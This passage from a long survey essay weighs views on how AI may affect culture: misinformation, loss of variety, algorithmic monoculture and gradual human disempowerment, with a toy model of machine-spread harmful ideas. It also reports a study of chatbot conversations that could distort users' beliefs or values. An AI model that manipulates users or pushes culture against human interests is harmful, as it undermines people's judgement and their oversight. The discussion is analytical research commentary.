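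Parts of the scenario have precedents. In 2019 customers withdrew money from Metro Bank, which was solvent, after rumours spread on WhatsApp. In 2024 false stories about the identity of an attacker in Southport spread while official information was slow to arrive, and riots followed. In Seger's account, neither case depended on AI. According to *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, false claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of the virus made it harder to coordinate a unified public response to the COVID-19 pandemic. This too was before generative AI was common. These cases show that bad information can produce bad collective decisions, but not how much AI adds. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports a finding by Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology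 and Security that people increasingly use AI tools to spread disinformation after terror attacks and similar events. This is evidence that people use the tools, but not that the tools have an effect.

The claim about AI governance is entirely an inference, but it would matter a great deal if true. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that safe models require working institutions to decide what "safe" means and to hold developers to it. If AI weakens those institutions, it also weakens a society's protection against every other danger from AI.

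### If everyone becomes sceptical

If people respond by believing nothing they cannot confirm, fabricated stories will mislead hardly anyone, and the worry about trusting the wrong sources will mostly disappear. But people will also disbelieve true warnings that they cannot confirm.

In a hypothetical town, a dangerous flood comes on one day in 1,000, and the authorities always send a text message when it does. If fake warnings arrive on one in 10,000 of the days without a flood, a resident who gets a message should think it about 91% likely to be real. If they arrive on one in 100 of those days, the figure falls to about 9%. Nobody has deceived her, and her doubt is justified, but she may well stay at home on the day of the flood. A way to tell the authorities' messages from fakes, such as a channel that forgers cannot imitate, would help her, but simply trusting messages more or less would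 not.

A bank run is worse in that a customer who knows the rumour is false still has a reason to withdraw her money if she expects others to believe it. Customers' scepticism protects the bank only if they know that others are sceptical too. Once a queue has formed, the same scepticism makes it harder for the Treasury to calm customers.

Scepticism may not stay uniform for long, though, because people still have to decide what to do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a possible learned helplessness in which they give up looking for the truth. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some people may instead retreat into private groups, where conversation can be safer but they hear fewer opposing views. Many may rely on signs such as follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would favour celebrities and politicians over ordinary citizens. That reliance could also send readers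 back to professional journalism. They think that whether this would be a loss for democracy may depend on how open, varied and transparent the trusted institutions are.

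## The view that the harm is a loss of variety

A language model asked what causes inflation may answer "monetary policy". Many economists would agree, so a fact-checker would find nothing false to correct. But a student who hears only this answer will not learn that other economists blame supply shocks or government deficits, and if millions of students ask the same model, those explanations lose most of their audience. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) uses the inflation question to suggest that unrepresentative answers may be a bigger problem than invented ones, because people can often check and correct an invented fact.

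On this view, AI does harm when it makes people more alike, even if it misleads nobody. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make the fullest case for it in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in Trends in Cognitive Sciences. They worry that people will become more alike in how they phrase things, which perspectives they take and how they reason. To illustrate variety in reasoning, the 2025 preprint by Sourati and colleagues cites research on how children group animals. Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped them by shared habitat or dependence on one another, while European-American children tended to group them by biological kind. Both groupings are valid, and they capture different things about the animals.

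### How a model narrows what people write

The narrowing begins with the training text. English speakers, people in rich countries and the well-off have written much more than their share of it, so even a model that copies the text perfectly will sound more like them than like everyone else.

Sourati and colleagues are only partly right when they also blame prediction itself, which they say favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers. The training penalty, −log *p*, is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that 60% of the texts give one-word answer A to a question, 30% give B and 10% give C. An ideal model that samples at random from its learned probabilities will give A, B and C in the same proportions, with no loss of variety.

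Real models narrow the range for other reasons. They learn rare facts less well than common ones. Developers also often lower a setting called temperature, which makes the models favour likely words. At half the neutral temperature, the program squares each probability and rescales the results, so the three answers appear 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. Raising the temperature is not enough to restore the lost variety, according to work that Sourati and colleagues cite.

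Preference tuning, the later stage of training, narrows the range further. If 55% of raters like a brisk, friendly reply and 45% like a formal one, training for the highest average approval will make nearly every reply brisk and friendly. Developers usually limit how far tuning can move the model from its earlier behaviour, which reduces the effect, but studies have still found less varied style and expression after tuning. Peterson suspects that raters also prefer one simple answer over a survey of several views.

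The harm depends largely on people consulting the same models. A few companies supply most of them, so people who would once have taken ideas from different friends, books and places now start from similar suggestions, and often accept one that is good enough. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article herself. Software that detects AI text would not flag the article, even though the model chose the films. Writers who all read Google's top results produce the same effect without AI, though at a higher cost per article. Later models may then train on the articles.

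*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety.

### Better advice for each, worse results for all

Even if each of these users chose well, the overall result may not be good. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which they call algorithmic monoculture. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can either have its own staff rank the candidates or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list still available.

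A small example shows how this goes wrong. Two firms hire from three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Ranking errors follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each firm's staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor's algorithm does so 60% of the time. If both firms use their own staff, the average hire is worth 1.241. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 1.277 and its rival's falls to 1.229. The rival therefore switches too, and both end up at 1.236, slightly below where they started. Neither can do better by switching back alone.

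The loss arises because the second firm has to take the runner-up on a list whose errors have already affected the first hire. With its own ranking, the second firm might have found a good candidate whom the vendor's list placed too low.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap, provided two conditions hold. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either must on average be better than the second choice on the same list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model but fail under some other patterns of error. In one standard model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms gain from sharing it.

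The losses can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, the firms lose about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in another model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

Hiring also differs from most of culture because two firms cannot hire the same person, while any number of people can use the same idea. The argument applies best where people gain by searching in different places, as when laboratories look for a cure or publishers look for a new novelist. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention potential hit songs that nobody picks up. The argument is weak for tasks like boiling eggs, where everyone can adopt the best method and lose nothing.

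### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson asks what happens when people can choose between a narrow source that is easy to use and a complete one that takes more effort. He defines knowledge collapse as the progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they believe is available and worth having. By this definition, a book in an archive counts as lost if nobody thinks it is worth opening.

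His simulation represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can do one of three things:

- pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, which stands for something like reading a full book or searching an archive;
- pay less for an AI sample, which in the default version always falls within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle;
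- do nothing.

In the model, public knowledge is a smoothed curve through the latest 100 samples. People earn more the closer their sample moves that curve to the truth, so neglected tails become more valuable, and people who notice this have a reason to sample them again. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and treats public knowledge as all there is to know.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge *p* and the truth *q* by the Hellinger distance, (1/√2) × √∫(√*p* − √*q*)² d*x*, which is 0 if the two curves are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if they are half price. Peterson's main result is that a 20% discount leaves public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does. Peterson gives a ratio of 3.2 for the half-price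 case, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

The result depends heavily on the settings. Cutting a normal distribution at 0.75 standard deviations from the mean removes about 45% of it, which represents a very narrow AI. With a cut at two standard deviations, which removes about 5%, Peterson finds a minimal effect. If people learn quickly which source has proved valuable, they largely make up for a moderate discount. Without new generations, the tails thin out once and then stay as they are, so there is no collapse. Collapse therefore requires people to forget that the tails existed. Peterson suggests that AI systems that summarise one another's summaries could cause the same forgetting much faster than human generations do.

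The simulation also doesn't allow for AI making rare knowledge easier to get, as a model does when it explains an obscure author to a beginner in her own language. It measures variety by distance from a true distribution, so it works better for beliefs about the causes of inflation than for wedding customs, which have no such distribution.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a collapse with a different cause. In their model, people who study a problem learn something about their own case and, as a by-product, add a little to what everyone knows. An AI system that gives good personal advice removes much of the reason to study. Each person decides better at first, but the shared stock of knowledge shrinks, and it eventually disappears if the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their effort readily enough. Beyond a certain point,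 more accurate advice makes people worse off in the long run. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how readily people cut back in the way the result requires, and that it is getting harder to assume that AI cannot create general knowledge. In a version of the model where AI does create some, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the stock shrinks but does not vanish.

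### A Western, English-speaking default

Sourati and colleagues describe AI pulling people towards the average of those who wrote most of its training text, rather than the average of humanity. The effect is therefore unequal, and an affluent American has less to lose than a writer in India. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a study in which Indian and American participants wrote with AI autocomplete. Writing became more similar within each group, and the Indians also began to sound more like the Americans. Accounts of rituals such as those of Diwali became generic.

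Peterson asked four models, in five different wordings, what philosophers think human well-being depends on. The answers mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum 1,080 times and Avicenna, one of the most influential Islamic philosophers, 83 times. Peterson also had the impression that the models named individual Western thinkers but summarised other traditions as general principles, which gives students no names from those traditions to look up. These counts are weak evidence about current models because they date from early 2024 and the question's wording may favour Western philosophy.

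The same test suggests that much of the missing variety was already in the models. Peterson measured variety with Shannon's index, which ecologists use for species: −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of mentions that go to item *i*. Dividing the index by its highest possible value gives an evenness score between 0 and 1. Answers to the plain question scored 0.55 on average, and answers to a request for thinkers from a named region, such as China or the Islamic world, scored 0.86. Asking for "diverse" philosophers did not help, so a user has to know roughly what is missing to ask for it.

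It is also unclear what a fair default would be. Peterson asked two small models to list twenty languages, 100 times each. They mentioned Italian 508 times and sign languages once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and about 68 million speak Italian. But those users are spread across more than 300 sign languages, so a list ranked by number of speakers would still leave most of these languages out. It would also exclude languages with no living speakers, which a historian might want.

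*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) sees the main problem as the power of AI companies rather than the loss of variety. It holds that similar output is not a problem in itself, but becomes one when people get most of their knowledge through a few models. The companies behind those models can then influence which topics the public thinks about at all.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, treats the loss of variety as a problem for governments. Its non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asks states to examine how tools such as automatic translation and voice assistants affect human language. It warns that endangered languages and local dialects could disappear as people use them less. It also encourages states to use AI to preserve them.

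### What variety is good for

The usual practical argument for variety is that people who think differently get stuck in different places, so one can carry on where another has given up. New ideas also often come from combining old ones from different fields or cultures. Variety helps only if people can recognise a better idea when someone else has it. They must also differ in ways that matter to the problem, since engineers with different accents may all design a bridge the same way.

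Sourati and colleagues treat variety of expression as a sign of variety in thought, which is a weak point in their case. A researcher who has a model polish her English may keep all her own ideas. The writer with the list of films still writes her own prose, but her choices are not her own. Measurements of style could exaggerate the change in the researcher's thinking and miss the change in the writer's.

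Some standardisation may even help. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that when language models reduce the variety of knowledge within a field, they also put that knowledge into consistent pieces that people in other fields can recombine. Whether people do this depends on how they use the models, and someone who accepts the first answer is not recombining anything.

A second practical argument for variety is that it provides resilience. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who compare lenders before the financial crisis to farms that all grow the same crop. The lenders had come to judge credit in similar ways, and they failed together when the economy declined. This benefit of variety is easy to overlook, because in normal years a lender with an unusual method just looks worse than the others. It is also hard to know which kinds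 of variety are worth preserving. Peterson notes that the Romans' recipe for concrete was lost, and that most people now recognise a few dozen plants where hunter-gatherers could identify thousands. Few city-dwellers would spend years learning those plants in case they needed them.

Communities may also have a claim to their languages and traditions that does not depend on how useful these are to outsiders. The United Nations *Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007) recognises Indigenous peoples' right to use their languages, histories and oral traditions and to pass them on to future generations. This right applies most clearly when someone obstructs it, for instance if a school or public office offers a service only through a model that handles the local language badly. It applies less clearly when a young speaker chooses to write in English because the model handles English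 better. Nobody forced her to, but she might have chosen differently if the model had been as good in both languages.

### Culture compared with an ecosystem

UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* (2001) calls cultural diversity "as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature". The comparison is strongest for shared weaknesses. An error in a model that everyone uses can affect them all, just as one pathogen can destroy a field of identical plants. In both nature and culture, variation also supplies the material for later adaptation.

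The comparison with species is less convincing about extinction. People can revive a forgotten idea from a book, but an extinct species is gone. This difference is smaller under Peterson's definition of collapse, because a book is no help if nobody believes it is worth reading. A written grammar also preserves only part of a language that nobody speaks. New culture appears much faster than new species. 刘 reports that the cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi thinks globalisation has reduced the number of languages while small new cultures keep emerging. Some people already avoid words that make them sound like a chatbot. But a new slang or musical style does not replace a lost language.

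Conservationists usually assume that a native species is worth keeping, even an unpleasant one. Few people think this of every cultural variant, since some are quack cures or customs that hurt people. An index borrowed from ecology would also record the disappearance of these as a loss of variety, so people have to judge for themselves which losses matter.

The total also depends on whether one measures variety within each place or across all of them. Suppose two towns each cook a single, different dish, and then each learns the other's dish and cooks both equally often. By Shannon's index, variety within each town rises from 0 to 0.69, variety across the two towns together stays at 0.69, and the difference between the towns disappears. Cooks in both towns have more choice, but a traveller between them no longer finds anything new. Trade and migration have often had this effect, and many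 people count it as a gain. The result of the autocomplete study was worse, because the writers became more alike within each country as well as between the two.

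## The view that culture could stop serving human interests

Measuring a culture's variety does not show whether it is good for the people who live in it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that culture has stayed roughly compatible with human welfare because it could not exist without living people. AI may end that dependence, and they think harmful ideas could then do more damage than was possible before.

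Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about the economy and the state. People steer these systems and culture partly on purpose, for instance by voting, boycotting a company, teaching children or criticising a book. People also influence all three without trying, because an economy needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and a religion needs believers. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this unintended influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

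### Why ideas have needed living people

Some cultural variants, such as recipes, crafts, money and ways of settling disputes, usually spread because they benefit the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses or by force. Biologists similarly distinguish mutualists, which help their hosts, from parasites, which harm them.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, culture's dependence on human hosts favoured helpful variants and limited the damage from parasitic ones. Communities with useful knowledge were more likely to prosper and pass it on, while ruinous customs tended to disappear as the communities that practised them lost out to their neighbours. They compare this to pain in animals. Natural selection doesn't favour comfort for its own sake, but animals that feel pain avoid injury and leave more offspring, so they end up with some protection anyway.

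They call the result an imperfect guardrail, and it may have been weaker than their argument suggests. Communities take a long time to fail, and people can pass on a harmful idea before it kills them. A commenter on Kulveit's *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* points out that toxic elixirs of immortality survived in China for centuries, while handwashing caught on only recently. If the guardrail was weak, AI has less protection to remove, but people were also less safe to begin with.

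### What changes when machines carry ideas

Unlike the printing press or the video camera, AI systems could eventually replace people as both makers and consumers of culture. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to welcome much of this. An AI companion can offer more patience and affection than most people get from their friends, and AI-made stories and songs are cheap and can suit each person's taste. Once a large part of cultural life runs through AI, people who stay out of it are at a disadvantage, much like someone who goes to court without a lawyer.

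Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have two effects on cultural evolution. The first is that ideas would spread more successfully if AI systems can easily understand them and pass them on, or if the ideas benefit AI systems. Video makers already cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms, and writers might come to cater to AI readers in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues offer Sydney, a volatile chatbot persona that surfaced in 2023, as an early and mostly harmless example.

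The second effect is faster cultural change, which would be dangerous even if human taste still decided what spread. With enough computing power, developers or AI systems could test huge numbers of cultural variants and find the ones people cannot resist, including more compelling conspiracy theories and more absolute moral doctrines. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam, online radicalisation and addictive games. Kulveit and colleagues call this learned resistance "cultural antibodies" and fear that new variants will arrive faster than people can develop resistance to them.

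The argument about speed doesn't require a new kind of host for ideas, and it already applies to any company that tests a hundred headlines to see which gets the most clicks. The argument about selection is more distinctive but more speculative, because it depends on AI systems passing ideas to one another on a large scale with little human involvement.

### Two degrees of disempowerment

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but matters less and less. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have modern tools, a wide digital audience and closer ties with other Indigenous nations, but whose cultures remain marginal within the states around them. AI systems would make most of what people read and watch, and human creators would work in niches or direct AI systems. Kulveit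 and colleagues say this is not obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would have less power to correct the culture if it drifted in a harmful direction.

The comparison illustrates how a culture can be lively and marginal at once, but it explains little about how human culture would become marginal. Indigenous peoples lost their position largely through conquest and the loss of their land, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that needs no violence.

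Absolute disempowerment is worse. Culture might change so fast that people could neither understand it nor benefit from it. It might also become actively harmful if networks of AI systems controlled most of what people know about the world and used people as a resource in ideological battles they barely follow. An ideology hostile to all humans has never had much chance of lasting, since it would run out of supporters. Kulveit and colleagues think it might last if AI systems could support it instead.

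They also doubt that the state could simply step in. A government with the power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture would also have great power over what its citizens believe, just when it might need them less for taxes and soldiers.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Kulveit's essay illustrates the role of human hosts with a disaster in southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British. An epidemic was already killing the herds, which made the prophecy more believable. By Kulveit's figures, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved to death within a year. Survivors had to ask the colonists for help.

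As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today, because it destroyed the community that followed it. He compares this to the trade-off between virulence and transmission in epidemiology. COVID-19 killed millions but left most of those it infected able to pass it on, while Ebola spreads poorly because it kills too many hosts too quickly. Kulveit thinks harmful ideologies face a similar limit, and that followers of the worst ones that survive tend to direct their violence at outsiders.

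The trade-off does not hold when a pathogen jumps between species. A virus that spreads mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another can kill every animal it infects in the second and still spread in the first. Ideas that spread mainly among AI systems could likewise harm the people who adopt them and keep spreading, so the limit that ended the prophecy would no longer apply.

The history only partly fits this argument. A commenter notes that the Xhosa now number more than nine million and are South Africa's second-largest ethnic group. Most of the prophecy's believers, or at least their families, outlived it. The prophecy also predicted that the dead would rise, and anyone could see that they did not, so it may have ended mainly because it failed publicly rather than because its believers died.

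People can drop an idea after seeing what it did to their neighbours, even if machines can copy the idea too. But this ability protects them only from ideas that fail quickly and visibly. Another commenter points out that when a belief is held all over the world, or does no immediate damage, people have no one else's example to learn from.

### A toy model of the limit

A toy model shows how machine copying could weaken the limit. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Suppose that each existing copy of an idea leads to *R* copies in the next period, where

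*R* = *h*(1 − *d*) + *m*

Here *h* is the number of copies made through people if the idea harms none of them, *d* is the share of human hosts it destroys before they can pass it on, and *m* is the number of copies made through machines. The idea spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1. With *h* at 1.5, the results are:

- If machines make no copies (*m* = 0), the idea persists only if it destroys fewer than a third of its human hosts.
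- If *m* = 0.6, it persists as long as it destroys fewer than about 73% of them.
- If *m* is above 1, it persists however many it destroys.

When *m* is below 1, the highest survivable value of *d* is 1 − (1 − *m*)/*h*. Each extra machine copy raises this value, so the limit starts to weaken long before machines can keep an idea going by themselves.

*Cognition spaces* (2026) sets out a fuller model of how common each meme becomes in a population of people and language models. In that model, agents tend to produce variants similar to the memes they meet most often. The toy model keeps *m* fixed, but in reality it depends partly on how people set up their AI systems. In the experiments of *Mind Viruses* (2026), for example, explicit warnings made AI agents immune to ideas that otherwise spread between them.

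The formula also assumes that machines keep running whatever happens to people. For now, though, people build, power and repair the machines. If machine copying fell in proportion to the number of people lost, the formula would be *R* = (*h* + *m*)(1 − *d*). With *h* at 1.5 and *m* at 1.1, the idea would then die out once it destroyed more than about 62% of its hosts, instead of surviving at any level of harm. This would protect only the people on whom the machines depend, since an idea that ruined a farming village, for example, might have no effect on the data centres.

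### Indifference and hostility

One critic of the essay objects that most ideas have never needed Xhosa people to spread them, so by the essay's reasoning world culture should have become as incompatible as possible with Xhosa survival, and it hasn't. Another commenter replies that such ideas would tend neither to help nor to harm the Xhosa, since killing people who aren't needed to spread an idea doesn't help it spread.

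The toy model supports the second commenter. Raising *d* always lowers *R*, so harm is in itself a disadvantage, but machine copying makes it a much smaller one. Suppose two ideas start out equally common, and one is harmless while the other destroys half its human hosts. With *h* at 1.5 and no machine copies, the harmless idea is 1,024 times as common after ten periods. If machines make ten copies of each idea per period, it is only about twice as common. A small advantage in some other respect could then make the harmful idea the more common one.

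An ideology can also do great damage to people whose belief it does not depend on. The British justified taking land with ideas that did not depend on Xhosa believers, and the Xhosa lost much of their land. That falls well short of extinction, but it is roughly what Kulveit means when he says that durable ideologies harm outsiders. If AI systems were the main carriers of an ideology, all humans would be outsiders to it.

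Kulveit doesn't expect ideas to drive people to destroy themselves, as the Xhosa prophecy did. He thinks it more plausible that successful ideas will persuade people to pour resources into spreading them by machine. The toy model can include this by letting an idea gain *b* machine copies for every human host it ruins. The idea also loses the *h* copies that host would have made, so harming hosts helps it spread whenever *b* is greater than *h*. This condition is hard to meet while people still pass on many ideas and *h* is 1.5, but if *h* fell to 0.2 because people had mostly stopped passing ideas to one another, even a small gain would be enough.

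The argument still does not explain why ideas that do well among AI systems would need human resources. Another commenter suggests that the most successful ideas may be those that language models are most likely to repeat, even if they are strange and do not tend to recruit people or make AI systems more powerful. Of the three advantages that Kulveit and colleagues list, only benefit to AI systems would clearly favor ideas that exploit people.

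### Whether wasted resources amount to a catastrophe

Kulveit gives several examples of how culture could stop serving human interests. People might come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and give their wealth to them. They might "merge" with AI and become its puppets, or plug themselves into machines that give constant pleasure and stop caring about anything else. An AI-mediated culture might gradually restrict people's freedom in the name of preventing harm. Ideological movements might claim to have solved morality and demand sacrifices for fairly random purposes. None of these requires AI systems to seize power, and elections could continue throughout.

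One commenter accepts that many people will use their resources badly, even by their own standards, but denies that this is a distinct crisis, because people already fall far short of the best use of their money. On this view, someone who gives everything to a foolish AI-made cause loses little compared with what nearly everyone loses through ordinary poor choices.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a standard for when such losses become a catastrophe. Permanent disempowerment requires people to lose their influence over the decisions that matter, with no realistic way to regain it. A generation that squanders its savings does not meet this standard, however much it wastes, if its children can choose differently. Some of Kulveit's examples could meet it, such as a legal transfer of power to AI successors that nobody can undo. A reader of the essay adds that if a persuasive ideology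 convinced everyone to upload their minds to computers, the human species would end without anyone using force.

Kulveit replies that wealth and votes do not protect people whose preferences have been captured. If the Xhosa had held a vote, he writes, they would have voted to kill the cattle. According to another reply in the discussion, persuasion needn't be superhuman to capture preferences, since the philosopher William MacAskill persuaded a substantial number of people to devote money and careers to unselfish causes. His success is good evidence that ideas can redirect resources on a large scale, but poor evidence of capture, because many of those people heard the counterarguments and would still endorse their choice.

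Social media already spread ideas whether or not the people who believe them are sane or powerful, and so far this has not threatened human survival. One commenter takes this as a sign that mild versions of the threat are likely but existential ones are not, and guesses that the existential ones have about a 10% chance of happening if people have capable AI advisers that do what their users intend. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people still supply most of the attention on social media and could withdraw it.

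### Memetic capture, a harm that people may not notice

Kulveit predicts that disempowerment "will probably feel fine", because people will develop a culture that explains why it is good. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, builds a theory on this possibility. Memetic capture means that AI systems progressively take over how communities produce, select, pass on and argue about ideas, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing and people can no longer recognise what has happened. The takeover has three parts:

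- Production: AI-made stories, music and analysis compete with human work for attention and income.
- Selection: algorithms decide which ideas reach people.
- Participation: AI companions, therapists and debating partners replace the people with whom someone would otherwise have worked out what to value.

Sahoo considers the third the most profound. Someone who reads an AI-written novel can still discuss it with friends, but if her closest confidant is a chatbot, the one she discusses it with is also a machine.

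The paper's central claim is that cultural disempowerment prevents people from noticing it. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting, but they judge their culture by standards they learned from it. If AI changes those standards, people will feel that they want something new, not that they have lost something. Sahoo's earlier *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a related problem called "cultural myopia", in which recommendation systems optimised for engagement do not show values that support human welfare, so those values fade from view without any censorship and society loses the ability to notice the change while it happens.

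Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes one way this could begin. People who build AI while believing it might be dangerous feel a tension, and an ideology that relieves it has a good chance of spreading. The belief that AI should replace humanity relieves it by letting them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. This belief can draw on older ideas, such as roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as "mind children".

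This explains why such a belief might spread but does not show whether it is false. The same method could explain the appeal of warnings about AI, which also offer believers a heroic role. Kulveit recognises this distinction and objects to successionism on separate grounds, for instance that most people want their children to inherit the future. He hopes that knowing about the pressure to adopt comforting beliefs will slightly protect people against it, which would mean that the concealment is incomplete.

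Sahoo also draws the contrast with economics and politics too sharply. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator knows what she has lost and has good reason to say so publicly. Political decline can be hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues describe governments in which elections continue while AI systems increasingly write the laws and advise on which ones to pass. Concealment is most plausible for the third part of memetic capture, because a lonely man who is happy with his AI companion has no loss to report.

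### Why people might resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, rejects the idea that society would slide into disempowerment without resistance. He criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes the risk worse. In his view, they treat technology as the main force in history and leave out how people interpret it, organise around it and resist it.

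His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the later attacks on threshing machines known as the Swing Riots. More recently, Hollywood writers took action in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also draws on reactance theory in psychology, which holds that people who feel their freedom is threatened are motivated to restore it. An AI system that acts like a strict carer might therefore provoke rebellion. He doubts the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the United States, the European Union and China have different institutions and are likely to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.

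Jedlička overstates when he says that Kulveit and colleagues use only reinforcing feedback. They discuss education, criticism, content moderation and learned resistance as ways people keep culture serving their interests. They also consider whether states, markets and culture could correct one another, though they argue that all these corrections may be too slow or may backfire. Jedlička is more convincing when he says that they pay little attention to organised conflict, which they mostly dismiss by supposing that AI would help governments prevent revolts.

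Jedlička's examples are less reassuring about culture than about work. The Luddites knew that machines threatened their living, yet he concedes that the direct impact of such movements was often short-lived. Resistance to a change in values would have to come from people who still held the old ones. Jedlička also expects some people to grow attached to AI companions and campaign on their behalf, much as Kulveit predicts. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. But he gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be global and permanent, since one country's failure could serve as a warning to others.

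### Whether a hidden harm can be tested

No observation could count against Sahoo's theory if objecting to AI's influence is treated as proof that others need protection, and not objecting is treated as proof that AI has already captured the person. The definition of memetic capture leaves the theory open to this problem because it includes people's failure to recognise the capture. To test the theory, researchers would have to assess separately what AI has replaced, whether people notice, and whether they are worse off.

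Replacement is the easiest to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed content AI systems create and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. Sahoo proposes an index of four scores: the share of attention that goes to human-made work, the share of selection decisions with meaningful human oversight, the share of social time spent with other people, and the variety of AI output compared with human output. The index would show a change even if nobody noticed it. But it measures how much people take part in culture, so someone would still have to judge whether the culture is good for them. A country where people spend their evenings reading one another's hateful pamphlets could score higher than one where they enjoy good novels written by AI.

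*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether people notice. The study used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common severe type, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

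In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher approval rate than the baseline, as one would expect if the harm felt good at the time. But the researchers also found users who had sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users eventually noticed the harm. The study doesn't show how many others never did, because it mostly measured the potential for harm within single conversations. It also can't detect a slow change in a society's values, because its standard is whether people act on the values they already have. The researchers' links are also mostly to one side of the debate. Two of the four helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic.

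*Parasitic Masquerade* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2026) suggests that the flow of information is another place to look for such harm. It reports a simulation of expert and casual human users alongside cooperative and exploitative machines. Only the humans could observe their surroundings directly, and those who knew less found it harder to investigate. In the parasitic scenarios, people appeared to be learning well, but the machines drove that result rather than people's own investigation. Information flowed mainly from humans to machines in every scenario, and the flow was more lopsided in the parasitic ones. The researchers knew which scenarios were parasitic because they had set them up, and nobody studying a real society would know this. Still, the simulation shows that a harm can be detectable even when it looks healthy from the outside.

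Researchers would find it harder to establish whether people are worse off. They could record what people value before they start using AI companions and ask them again after several years, or pay some regular users to stop for a few months and then ask which way of living they prefer. They could also compare countries, since Jedlička expects differences between them. It would support the claim of concealed harm if most people who stopped wished they had done so sooner, and count against it if most went back for good reasons.

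Neither result would settle how to judge a change that took generations. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western belief in individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. Those cultures' disapproval does not show that AI, or anything else, captured the people who now hold the belief, nor does those people's approval show that they were right to adopt it.

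## The view that AI is one more cultural technology

Some social scientists doubt that AI does anything to culture that earlier inventions did not, an assumption behind all the fears about lost knowledge, variety and control. They think people have met most of these problems before, with printing, markets or social media, and that this history is a better guide than speculation about machine minds.

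### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

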